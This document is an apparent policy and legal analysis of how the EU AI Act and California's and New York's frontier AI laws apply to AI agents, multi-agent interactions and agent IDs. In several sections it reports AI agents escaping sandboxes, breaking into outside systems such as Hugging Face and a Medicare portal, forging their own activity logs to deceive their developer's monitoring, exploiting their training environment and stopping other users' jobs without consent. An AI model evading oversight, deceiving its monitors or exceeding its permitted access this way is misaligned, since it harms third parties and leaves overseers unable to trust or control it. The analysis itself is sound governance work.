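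In Australia, the dispute has mainly been about notification. An OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, in June, but the government only learned of it in September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), in the magazine Information Age, reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and that by November the government was preparing tougher rules. PYMNTS, citing Reuters, reports that after another episode, which involved a German website, OpenAI said the industry has no established standard for disclosing such behavior.

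The delay was long compared with the other cases. OpenAI informed Hugging Face a day after connecting its agents to the breach, and Anthropic notified its victims three days after identifying the incidents. No AI-specific rule determined either interval. Even if the EU's code covered testing, it would not have required faster notice in Australia, because its deadlines apply to reports to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities in the EU. A government outside the EU would still depend on its own law or on the company to learn that an agent had been inside its systems.

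## California's and New York's frontier AI laws

California's law on reporting dangerous AI incidents, SB 53, was already in place when OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into outside systems. It took effect on January 1, 2026, and New York's counterpart, the RAISE Act, takes effect a year later. Unlike the EU's AI Act, neither law has a general exemption for models in testing. Yet California officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face breach, because SB 53 defines a reportable incident narrowly. New York's law uses the same definition.

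### Who must comply

Both laws apply to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. A frontier model is a foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) whose training used more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year is a large frontier developer. Most of the duties and the main penalties apply only to large frontier developers.

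The laws would probably not cover the vendor of the hotel's purchasing agent even if the vendor fine-tuned a frontier model slightly, because a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, that much computing power.

The two laws are similar because New York rewrote its own. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Wiley, the governor signed the original act on December 19, 2025, and on March 27, 2026, signed an amendment that replaced its provisions with text close to California's. The comparison below uses the amendment, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the enacted text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of a database of AI laws.

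| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after determining that it happened, or learning enough to reasonably believe so |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives ordinary reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
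| Summaries of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the office agrees to |
| Registration | None | A disclosure statement every two years, and a share of the office's costs |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

### What developers must publish

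California and New York require large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that describes how they manage catastrophic risk. The framework must cover, among other things, how the company decides that a model's capabilities are dangerous, reduces the danger, uses outside assessors and protects the weights of unreleased models. Each company writes its own rules and violates the law if it breaks them, but neither state sets a required level of safety.

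Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or substantially modifies an existing one. The report lists basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments. Neither law mentions tools, memory or subagents, so a company can publish a complete report that describes its model mainly as a chatbot.

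The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has already accused OpenAI of breaching the duty to follow its own framework by failing to publish risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Outsiders can check an accusation like this fairly easily by comparing what a company promised with what it published. It would be much harder for them to check whether the company manages its agents as the framework describes. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

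Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties under either framework law, and the penalties are small. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, California's maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.01 percent of revenue, whereas the EU can fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its revenue.

### Federal law has not displaced them

SB 53 gives way to any federal law that preempts it, but Congress has not passed one. A June House draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A September Senate draft would have overridden state AI laws, imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block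 unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). In November, Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expected members of the new Congress to pursue stricter rules but noted that a bill would have to survive a presidential veto.

President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state's statute, and no court appears to have blocked California's or New York's law. Illinois enacted a similar law on July 6, 2026, that also requires an audit by an independent third party, which no other state does (Dunne, 2026, *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*).

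In both states, officials can also designate a federal reporting requirement that is at least as strict as the state's own. A developer that follows the designated requirement then satisfies the state's reporting duty too, though New York would still require a copy of each report.

### Where agents come in

Neither law uses the word "agent", but the definition of catastrophic risk describes things that agents do. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

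- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

A chatbot could do the first. The other two mostly require a model with scaffolding that lets it act. The definition covers harm that a model causes together with other software, as long as the model materially contributed. A company therefore can't escape the law just by arguing that a payment tool, rather than the model, moved the money.

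The word "user" also settles a question that the EU's code leaves open. If the hotel counts as the user, a purchasing agent that evaded only the hotel's control would meet the control part of the definition. The towel agent would still fall far outside the full definition because the harm is too small.

The single-incident requirement fits agents less well. If a million instances of the same agent each stole just over $1,000, the total would exceed $1 billion, but the attorney general would have to show that the thefts were one incident. A shared cause, such as a flaw in the model's training, would support that argument, but the statutes do not explain how to decide whether separate thefts count as one incident.

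The duties on internal use go further than any duty in the EU Act that clearly applies before release. A large developer's framework must describe how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, including the risk of "a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". The developer must also review its safeguards before using a model extensively inside the company. IM1, the research model behind most of the Hugging Face breach, would be covered if OpenAI trained it with more than 10^26 operations, even though OpenAI never meant to release it.

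In August, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused some internal work on its upcoming model Astra until it had stronger security controls, after Astra reached a threshold for autonomous cyberattacks. The state laws give companies a reason to write down in advance when they will pause such work. But each company chooses its own threshold, and the summaries of internal risk that it sends to the state are exempt from public records laws.

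### The incident definitions and the summer's escapes

Both states define a critical safety incident in four clauses. Applying them to the July disclosures gives the following results.

| Clause | OpenAI's agents | Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to, or theft or modification of, a frontier model's weights that causes death or bodily injury | Fails: no injury | Fails: no injury |
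| Harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes | Almost certainly fails: far too little damage | Almost certainly fails: far too little damage |
| Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury | Fails: no injury, though control was lost | Fails: no injury |
| Deception by a frontier model to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Unclear | Probably fails: no known deception of Anthropic |

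The clause on materialized risk comes closest to describing a break-in. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI notes that OpenAI's agents carried out a cyberattack, apparently without express human instruction, so the conduct seems to fit. OpenAI could reply that the agents were still under oversight, since its security team had monitoring that eventually raised an alert. That argument would probably not matter, because a catastrophic risk is defined as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and it materializes only when harm on that scale occurs. Nothing published about the breach suggests damage near $1 billion, and a fall in a company's share price does not count.

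Requiring bodily injury leads to odd results for agents, which mostly act through computers. If an agent that runs on a frontier model and controls a hotel's heating locks out the staff, and a guest is burned, this is a reportable loss of control. But it is not one if agents escape their developer's control and steal $900 million without injuring anyone or deceiving the developer. Legislators chose this result through late amendments, which, according to a California State Assembly analysis, limited some categories of incident to those that actually result in harm.

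#### Deception of the developer

The deception clause is the only one that requires no actual harm and the only one that OpenAI's breach could plausibly meet. Each of its parts raises a different question.

The model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer, so deceiving Hugging Face or a customer would not count. The message board alone is weak evidence, because agents leaving each other notes in a shared service may not be deceiving anybody. Mission Local, citing METR's independent report on the breach, says that agents also faked parts of their own activity logs. False logs mislead OpenAI, which monitors the agents, so this requirement is probably met.

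The deception must also have happened outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". This exclusion is narrower than in Mission Local's summary, which limits the reporting duty to incidents outside an evaluation. OpenAI designed ExploitGym to measure how well a model attacks software, not whether it would deceive OpenAI about what it was doing, for instance by forging its logs. OpenAI could object that finding weaknesses in a computer system includes finding those in the sandbox, but that would stretch "this behavior" from deception to hacking in general. The exclusion would fit a test in which researchers tempt a model to disable its monitoring to see whether it does. Some of the early activity in May also took place in a training run, not an evaluation.

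The last part is the hardest to judge. The deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", but the laws do not specify a baseline for measuring the increase. One natural baseline is the company's own earlier assessment. If OpenAI's assessment assumed that sandboxes would hold its agents, the joint attack by about 700 agents on an outside company showed that the risk was higher than OpenAI had thought. The opposing view is that the agents were trying to get the answers to a test, which is very different from killing 50 people. Both positions are reasonable, but the first seems stronger because the clause concerns the risk that the conduct reveals, not the agents' goals.

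California's emergency office took the narrower view. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, testified at an August 10 hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. He testified more than two weeks before OpenAI published its fuller account, and before METR's report came out. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is true, but it leaves open whether forged logs meet the deception clause.

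Anthropic's incidents fit the clause less closely. Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack after identifying the target as real, which is alarming, but its written reasoning recorded this openly. The models also did not have to get past a barrier.

#### What a report would have changed

If the deception clause did apply, OpenAI would have owed California a report by August 4, which was 15 days after its staff connected the alert to the intrusion. New York's deadline would have been July 23, had its rule been in force. OpenAI announced the breach publicly on July 21, so neither deadline would have given officials much earlier notice.

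New York's wording could matter when, as in May, one team notices warning signs but the company's leaders don't learn how significant they are. The law's reporting deadline runs from when the developer learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, and a company would find it hard to argue that it had not learned what one of its own teams knew. It is debatable whether the facts known in May were enough, since no outside company had yet been attacked.

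State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits and a means of shutting models down. According to Mission Local, OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but since the breach has called for a stronger SB 53. An audit requirement would address a gap in outside oversight. OpenAI let the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigate the breach, but limited them to 18 days of activity, from June 26 through July 13, and they agreed not to examine how well the company had responded.

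Officials can still act without a reportable incident. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, alleging that a lack of safeguards led to the hack (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). If a court applied SB 53, a claim that OpenAI failed to follow its own framework on internal use would be stronger than a claim that it failed to report, because the framework duty has no injury threshold.

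*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy and concludes that California will need to ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. By that standard, the reporting duty initially fell short, because it didn't cover the summer's most informative AI incidents, or at least officials thought it didn't. Dropping the injury requirement for loss of control would bring most of those incidents under the duty.

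### How the laws count compute

Both states count operations in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes the developer makes. If a company uses 7 × 10^25 operations on a model's first training stage and 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 9 × 10^25, just under the threshold. If the company then uses another 2 × 10^25 to develop the next version from the same model, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, and the new version is a frontier model.

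Kaplan disclosed that most of the 2026 Claude models fell below the threshold. If Kaplan's figure includes every stage of training, as the laws require, none of those models is a frontier model in either state. If it counts only the newest round of training on top of an older model, some could still exceed the threshold. Counting cumulative compute makes sense for agents, because models learn much of what makes them useful as agents during reinforcement learning. It doesn't help when a company reaches the frontier with less total compute.

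If Claude Opus 4.7 is below the threshold, Anthropic would still be a frontier developer, because a company becomes one by training, or starting to train, a single model above the threshold and stays one when its next model is smaller. But its framework and transparency reports have to cover only its frontier models, and an event counts as a critical safety incident only if it involves one. SB 53 would therefore not require Anthropic to report to California even if Opus 4.7 had injured someone while out of control, though it encourages developers to report such incidents.

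California's whistleblower protection is wider. It covers employees who assess or manage safety risks at frontier developers, and it applies to foundation models with no minimum compute. An Anthropic safety researcher who believed that an efficiently trained model posed a substantial danger of catastrophe could report it to the attorney general with legal protection. New York's act has no such provision.

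By January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition of a frontier model so that it covers models at the frontier. It must consider whether a developer can tell in advance that a model will qualify and whether outsiders can verify this. A compute threshold meets both criteria well, and a capability test would do worse, which may explain why legislators still use compute. The legislature would have to pass any change the department recommends.

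### Regulating the company or the model

Another solution is to base regulation on the company rather than the model. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose regulating the large companies that develop the most powerful AI, identified by a feature such as yearly spending on AI research and development. They argue that risks such as weak security or careless internal use come from how a company works rather than from any one model. Their approach would also spare startups and would not depend on a compute threshold that can become outdated within a year.

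The Hugging Face breach supports this argument because several of the failures, such as the mishandled warnings in May, were organizational. According to Axios, OpenAI also found that some training had rewarded agents for exploiting their environment when their proper tools failed. An evaluation of the finished model could have revealed the resulting behavior, but not the missing handover between two teams.

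Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, revenue and past training determine which companies have duties, while compute determines which models those duties cover. Applying the framework and reporting duties to all of a large frontier developer's general-purpose models would remove the problem that Kaplan's statement exposes. This would add little work, since a company that already has a framework could extend it to its other leading models.

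The main objection is that small companies can also build capable agents. Neither law imposes duties on a startup that trains an excellent model with less than 10^26 operations, or on a company like Andon Labs, which builds its agents on other companies' models. California's legislature recognized part of the problem, acknowledging in its findings that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that new legislation may then be needed.

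This gap is more serious for some kinds of small company than others. When a vendor builds an agent on a frontier model, the model's developer still has duties and can cut off access if the agent becomes dangerous. When a startup trains its own model, or a vendor uses one with freely available weights, there may be no regulated company. A revenue test makes this worse, because a startup can raise and spend billions before it earns $500 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would cover that startup, but not the vendor. Lowering the thresholds far enough to cover vendors would bring in thousands of companies, most of them making products like the towel agent.

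Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. In November, Reason magazine published an article arguing that the ban would criminalize today's AI. If that is right, the traits also describe today's leading agents, which have all the abilities of their models and gain more from their scaffolding. A vendor that has trained no model could even violate the ban if adding tools and memory to a model gave it one of the traits. The bill would close the gap for small companies, but by prohibiting their products rather than requiring safeguards. It has not become law, and in November Casar prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

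## Agents from different companies acting together

The EU's AI Act and the two state laws each place duties on individual companies for their own models, products or conduct. When one company's agents interact with other companies' agents and tools, harm can result even if each company's software works as specified.

### Shared protocols

The hotel's four instances are comparatively easy to supervise because one vendor wrote their instructions and built the software that logs and stops them. When the hotel's agent negotiates with a supplier's sales agent, nobody has the same oversight of the whole exchange. Nugteren's policy brief for the Mila AI institute in Quebec, *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, focuses on this second situation.

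Two open standards are making it common for agents from different companies to act together. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, gives agents a uniform way to find and use outside tools and data, so a company can write one connector to its booking system and serve agents from many vendors. Agent2Agent, a Google protocol that the nonprofit Linux Foundation took over in 2025, lets agents from different companies exchange descriptions of their abilities, pass on tasks and return results. Neither protocol determines which facts an agent should keep confidential or who pays if an exchange goes wrong.

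*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Hammond, Chan and colleagues, distinguishes three types of failure. In miscoordination, agents with compatible goals fail to cooperate, for example when two of a hotel's agents order the same towels. In conflict, agents with competing goals harm each other or outsiders. In collusion, agents cooperate in a way that harms others, such as customers who pay inflated prices.

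### How groups behave differently from single agents

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model that behaves well alone also behaves well in a team. In one task, agents built software to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Either one agent did all the work, or a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents that ran on the same model.

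The instructions were to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and spend at most $1,000 per patient on average, but meeting both goals was impossible. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to treat at least 27 to meet the first goal. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so the average would be at least $1,445. The experiment therefore measured how much safety the agents gave up to save money.

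With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models in the study, the sepsis detection rate of the teams' software was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agents' software. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 and 1 for the two other models. In a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of a team on another task.

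Much of the sepsis gap came from diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to each other. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software and to fix the harm they found. After Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for these differences, the single agent's average advantage fell from 24 points to 4. The explanation worked less well for the recommender.

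Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, an agent with authority to change any other agent's work. A company can appoint such a lead only for its own team, because it cannot give its agent authority over another company's software.

All of these teams shared a goal. In experiments by Paliskara and colleagues, each agent served a different user, which is closer to a market. When 4 to 16 researchers' agents shared a computing budget, teams running on Claude Opus 5 achieved 30 percent of the best possible result, compared with 64 percent for a single agent serving everyone. In larger teams, many agents did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen. Agents on OpenAI's and Alibaba's models stopped or shrank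 other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while those on Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually had better overall results, so measuring only group performance would not show the harm to individual users.

Communication did not always help either. In a simulated clinic, Opus 5 agents that could not message one another met the needs of urgent and displaced patients 81 percent of the time, compared with 69.5 percent for agents that could. Clear instructions to every agent raised the result to about 95 percent, higher than a single agent achieved. Among Opus 5 runs that had failed at group food orders, 73 percent succeeded when agents were made to read their messages before ordering, compared with about 46 percent when the runs were just repeated. Both remedies required someone who could set rules for every agent, which in a real market would often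 be the operator of the shared platform.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) illustrates why tests of individual agents can miss such effects. Groups of nine agents had eight jobs to complete. Groups running on Sol, an OpenAI model, completed 7.25 jobs on average when each agent received a different number in its prompt, and 5.12 when all nine received the same number. Across all groups, the two conditions used the same prompts and differed only in how the numbers were distributed among groups. Agents also chose one of the options almost equally often in the two conditions (160 and 158 times out of 216).

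None of these experiments settles how agents from rival companies would treat each other. Srinivasan and colleagues used only Claude models, and Paliskara and colleagues report results for each model separately. Nugteren cites a study in which Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Meta's Llama 2 70B together produced vulnerable software in 43 percent of cases, compared with less than 3 percent for either model alone. But both models are old, and in that study an adversary deliberately combined them.

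The real-world evidence is also mixed. In the Flash Crash of 2010, a large sell order set off reactions among many firms' trading programs, briefly erasing almost $1 trillion in market value. According to Nugteren, no individual system malfunctioned. The trading programs were much simpler than today's agents. Paliskara and colleagues cite news reports that a swarm of OpenAI agents hijacked a public German wiki in the spring of 2026. These were modern agents, but they all belonged to one company.

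### A medical secret in a notes field

Suppose the supermarket chain starts using its recruitment agent to hire temporary cashiers through an online marketplace for shift work. A staffing agency uses its own agent to offer workers there. The marketplace's tool has a notes field and, as documented, forwards the notes to every employer with an open shift.

A staffing agency has told its agent to explain any gaps in a worker's availability, so that employers don't mistake illness for unreliability. For one cashier, the agent writes "dialysis on Tuesdays and Thursdays". A supermarket's agent, which has instructions to prefer people who are likely to complete their shifts, ranks the cashier last of 15 for a Saturday shift, even though the cashier could easily have worked that day. By then, the agents of 40 other employers have also stored the note.

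Each component met its own specification, but the cashier lost a day's work and had a medical condition disclosed. From December 2027, the EU Act would treat the companies involved as follows.

| Company | Role under the Act | Main duty that bears on the note |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor of the recruitment agent | Provider of a high-risk system | Manage foreseeable risks and monitor the product after sale |
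| Supermarket chain | Deployer of that system | Oversee it and suspend it if it poses a risk |
| Staffing agency | Deployer of its own agent | Very little, if its agent is not high-risk |
| Marketplace | Supplier of a tool | Agree in writing to help the vendor comply |
| Developers of the models | Providers of general-purpose models | None specific to the note, which is not a systemic risk |

The vendor has the heaviest duties. It can foresee that an agent that reads free text from strangers will come across health details, and it could filter them out. Nugteren notes that Article 72(2) also requires providers to keep analyzing, after sale, how their systems interact with other systems. But the vendor sees only its own side of each interaction, so it would have the note but not the instruction that led the agency's agent to write it.

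The agency's agent is harder to classify. It would probably be high-risk if it chose which workers to propose, but probably not if it only described their availability. The Commission's draft guidelines would treat linked components as one AI system if together they influence a high-risk decision. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, this extends to agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose.

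The rule would stop a vendor from splitting a recruitment product into several small agents to avoid the high-risk duties. It fits the cashier's case poorly, because the agency and the supermarket's vendor never planned a joint product. Even if an authority treated their agents as one system, the authority would still have to identify a provider for a system that nobody developed or sold as a whole.

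The marketplace's tool stores and forwards text, so it may not be an AI system. Gardhouse and colleagues consider companies like this perhaps the hardest case, because their tools are central to what agents can do, yet the companies are neither model providers nor system providers. The Act affects them mainly through contracts.

### Contracts with suppliers

Article 25(4) requires the recruitment agent's vendor to have a written agreement with its model supplier. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, the article also covers any company that supplies a tool, service or component "used or integrated" in a high-risk system. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), a report by a Brussels think tank, explains that the aim is to let providers that depend on outside suppliers meet all their obligations.

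Such an agreement could have protected the cashier. If the marketplace had told the vendor that anyone could write anything in the notes field, the vendor could have stopped its agent from reading that field, though the other 40 employers would still have received the note.

In practice, the vendor and the marketplace may have no agreement. With a shared protocol, the supermarket could connect the marketplace's tool itself after buying the agent, and the vendor might never learn of it. If the agent found a new marketplace on its own, there would be even less time to negotiate. It is unclear whether a tool that a customer adds counts as "used" in the vendor's system, but the planned guidelines on Article 25 could settle this. Article 25(4) probably doesn't cover the agency, because it trades with the supermarket and doesn't supply a component to the vendor.

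The article also exempts companies that offer tools to the public under a free and open-source license, unless the tool is a general-purpose model. A marketplace could publish its connector under such a license, though the commercial service behind it would presumably remain covered. The duty applies only to high-risk systems, so the same companies would not need an agreement under the Act if they traded towels.

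The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for these contracts. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt this will be enough to produce the information exchange that agents require. Standard terms would at least help small vendors, which have little bargaining power against a large marketplace.

### Reporting an incident with several causes

Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they occur. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link", and no later than 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

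The legal test for causation is not especially strict. The Act's definition of a serious incident, quoted in draft guidance by the European Commission (2025), covers systems that lead to harm "directly or indirectly". A ranking based on another agent's note would probably meet that test. Severity is the greater obstacle. A violation of fundamental rights can be a serious incident, but Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, explains that under the draft the violation must significantly interfere with those rights on a large scale. Exposing one cashier's illness would not qualify, but exposing the illnesses of 5,000 workers through the notes field might.

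Someone must also work out what happened, using evidence held by different companies. The vendor or the supermarket has a log of the ranking, the agency has the instruction, and only the marketplace knows who received the note. Nugteren cites a 2025 study in which AI models identified the agent responsible for a team's failure 53.5 percent of the time, and the step where it went wrong only 14.2 percent of the time. Human experts needed more than 30 hours to label the failure logs and were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of cases. Current models may do better, but they would still need the logs from every company.

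Article 55's reporting duty for models with systemic risk depends on a causal link because the definition of a serious incident includes one, although the article itself does not mention it. The models' developers would probably have nothing to report about the cashier. For larger failures, the Commission has published a reporting template and says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This could make companies more willing to report a failure they share with others.

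The amended Act is less fragmented than Nugteren suggests. Nugteren argues that no authority would get the complete picture, because model providers report to the AI Office and system providers to national authorities. According to the European Commission's *Article 75* page, providers report to the AI Office about any high-risk system it supervises, including most of those that come from the same company as their model. National authorities must report every other serious incident to the Commission, which includes the AI Office. If an authority cannot get the model information it needs for an investigation, it can ask the AI Office to enforce access, and the Office must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days.

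The Commission could therefore receive most of the reports about one event. But it would receive no report from the marketplace, and probably none from the agency, because neither has a duty to report.

### Proposals for applying the Act across companies

Nugteren, who also manages responsible AI programs at Microsoft, makes nine recommendations. Most would work through guidance, technical standards and more expertise at the AI Office, without amending the Act.

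If a provider can foresee that its agent will interact with other agents, Nugteren wants it to test those interactions before sale. The provider could not test every possible partner, but it could examine how the agent responds to competitive pressure, conflicting instructions and systems with different goals. Model developers would document known tendencies and state what they had not tested. Vendors and deployers would do most of the testing in the agent's intended setting, which they know. For the recruitment agent, this could mean a week of trading with simulated agencies, some of which reveal too much. Such a test would be cheap and would probably expose the problem with the notes. The varied results of Srinivasan and colleagues suggest that the test would have to closely resemble the agent's real work.

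For agents in use, the brief calls for logs that investigators can use to reconstruct an interaction and identifiers that show which agents took part. Customers would get templates for requiring these features when they buy an agent. Providers would also have to disclose when several agents contributed to an output. That disclosure alone would do little for the cashier, who would learn that three companies' software was involved but not which company's software had revealed the illness.

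After an incident, the AI Office would coordinate investigations across companies. Users, researchers and civil society groups could report suspected failures. Article 85 already lets anyone complain to a national authority about a violation of the Act, and companies that build on a general-purpose model can already complain to the European Commission about its provider. But both channels require a suspected violation, while the proposal would let outsiders report a harmful pattern even if no company had clearly broken a rule.

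The most far-reaching recommendation is that the Commission consider adding agents above some threshold of autonomy or capability to the high-risk list, whatever their purpose. Nugteren suggests taking into account how much an agent acts unprompted and how sensitive its tools are. This could cover the agency's agent, which handles health information, but also the hotel's purchasing agent, which can spend money unprompted. The vendor of an agent that buys towels would then have much the same duties as a recruitment vendor. That seems excessive, and stricter duties for each agent separately would still leave no one responsible for what happens when the agents interact.

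Gardhouse and colleagues propose that the AI Office or another central body pool the information authorities already collect under the Act. They argue that dealing with interacting agents requires information about the whole ecosystem, which no single company can obtain. Pooling would be an easy first step, especially since incident reports already go to the Commission. It could reveal, for example, that ten vendors' agents had failed after contact with the same marketplace. But the pool would include only what companies must report, and the draft threshold for rights violations would exclude most small failures. It would be more useful if vendors could also report minor incidents voluntarily.

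### What other law already covers

One reply to these proposals is that ordinary law already deals with harm that several companies cause together. Nugteren partly accepts this and leaves cartel-like collusion to competition law. Gardhouse and colleagues say that contract law, tort law and financial regulation already govern the settings where agents work, but leave the analysis for later.

Competition law covers only some coordinated pricing. Suppose six agencies' agents set hourly fees in the marketplace, each instructed to charge as much as it can without losing bookings. When one agent cuts its fee from €24 to €22, the others match it within seconds, so the cut wins no extra bookings and all six soon return to €24. EU law prohibits agreements and concerted practices between competitors, but a company may independently adapt to its rivals' behavior. If the agents only read public fees,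 the result is probably lawful, even if employers pay as much as they would to a cartel. The AI Act would not help employers either, because setting fees is not a high-risk use.

The legal position changes if the marketplace's tool proposes a minimum fee. In 2016, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on Eturas, a Lithuanian travel booking system whose operator had sent a message announcing a cap on discounts. The court held that travel agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part in a concerted practice unless they distanced themselves from it. With agents, courts would have to decide whether a company knows about a message that only its software has read.

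Contract law protects people who have a contract. The supermarket can demand terms from its vendor, and the cashier may have a claim against the agency. But the cashier has no contract with the vendor or the marketplace.

Tort law can apply without a contract, and a company's specification does not determine its legal duties. A court could find the agency negligent for telling its agent to explain absences without telling it to withhold medical details. If several companies are at fault, many legal systems let the victim recover the full loss from any one of them. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold after December 9, 2026, also cover software and take into account the foreseeable effects of products that connect to it. They compensate for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for a missed shift.

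The cashier's best claims would probably be against the agency under data protection law, for revealing health information, and against the supermarket under discrimination law. Discrimination law can apply even if nobody intended to treat the cashier unfairly.

Existing law can therefore assign responsibility for much of this harm once the facts are known, but it is much weaker at uncovering them. The cashier knows only that someone else got the Saturday shift, and few people would sue over about €100 in lost wages to find out why. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the AI Act itself gives individuals no right to sue. The Act could still help by ensuring that evidence exists, which makes the proposals for shared logs and joint investigations more valuable than a broader high-risk category. A duty to keep logs would be especially useful if it covered the marketplace, because every copy of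 the note passed through its tool.

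## Proposals to identify and register agents

To find out who exposed the cashier's illness, an investigator would first need to know which agent wrote the note and which company was using it. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) proposed attaching a record to each running agent so that this would be easy to look up. They modeled it on aircraft tail numbers, which identify individual planes and can be used to find their maintenance histories. Such a record would provide what *How to Count AIs* calls thin identity, a link from an AI's action to the person or company responsible for it.

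### What an agent ID contains

An agent ID consists of a unique string, called the identifier, and a set of attributes. In the simplest version, one half of the identifier stands for the system, such as the current release of the hotel's purchasing product, and the other half stands for the instance. The attributes can be any useful information about the instance. Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest including a system card (a developer's document about a system's abilities and test results), a database of incidents involving the system, and the IDs of any instances that started this one or that it started. These IDs would link the hotel's purchasing agent to its three subagents.

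The ID belongs to an instance, not a product, because copies of one product can behave differently. Users give them different instructions, and an attacker may hijack only one copy. If a user saves a session and reopens it later, the instance would keep its ID, since earlier incidents may help explain its behavior. For example, a purchasing agent that still had its January notes in June would keep its January ID and a record of any incidents since then. If the developer replaces the model, the system half of the identifier should change.

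The company that runs the agent for its users, in this case the software vendor, would issue the ID, and whoever deals with the agent would check it. Someone could alter an ID in transit, forge one in the vendor's name, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Ordinary web encryption prevents alteration, and a digital signature from the vendor exposes forgeries. To stop someone from reusing a genuine ID, the vendor has to bind it to the agent's own messages, much as existing standards bind a record of origin to a photo.

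A genuine ID can still contain wrong information. As of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the system card.

### Proving that an agent may act

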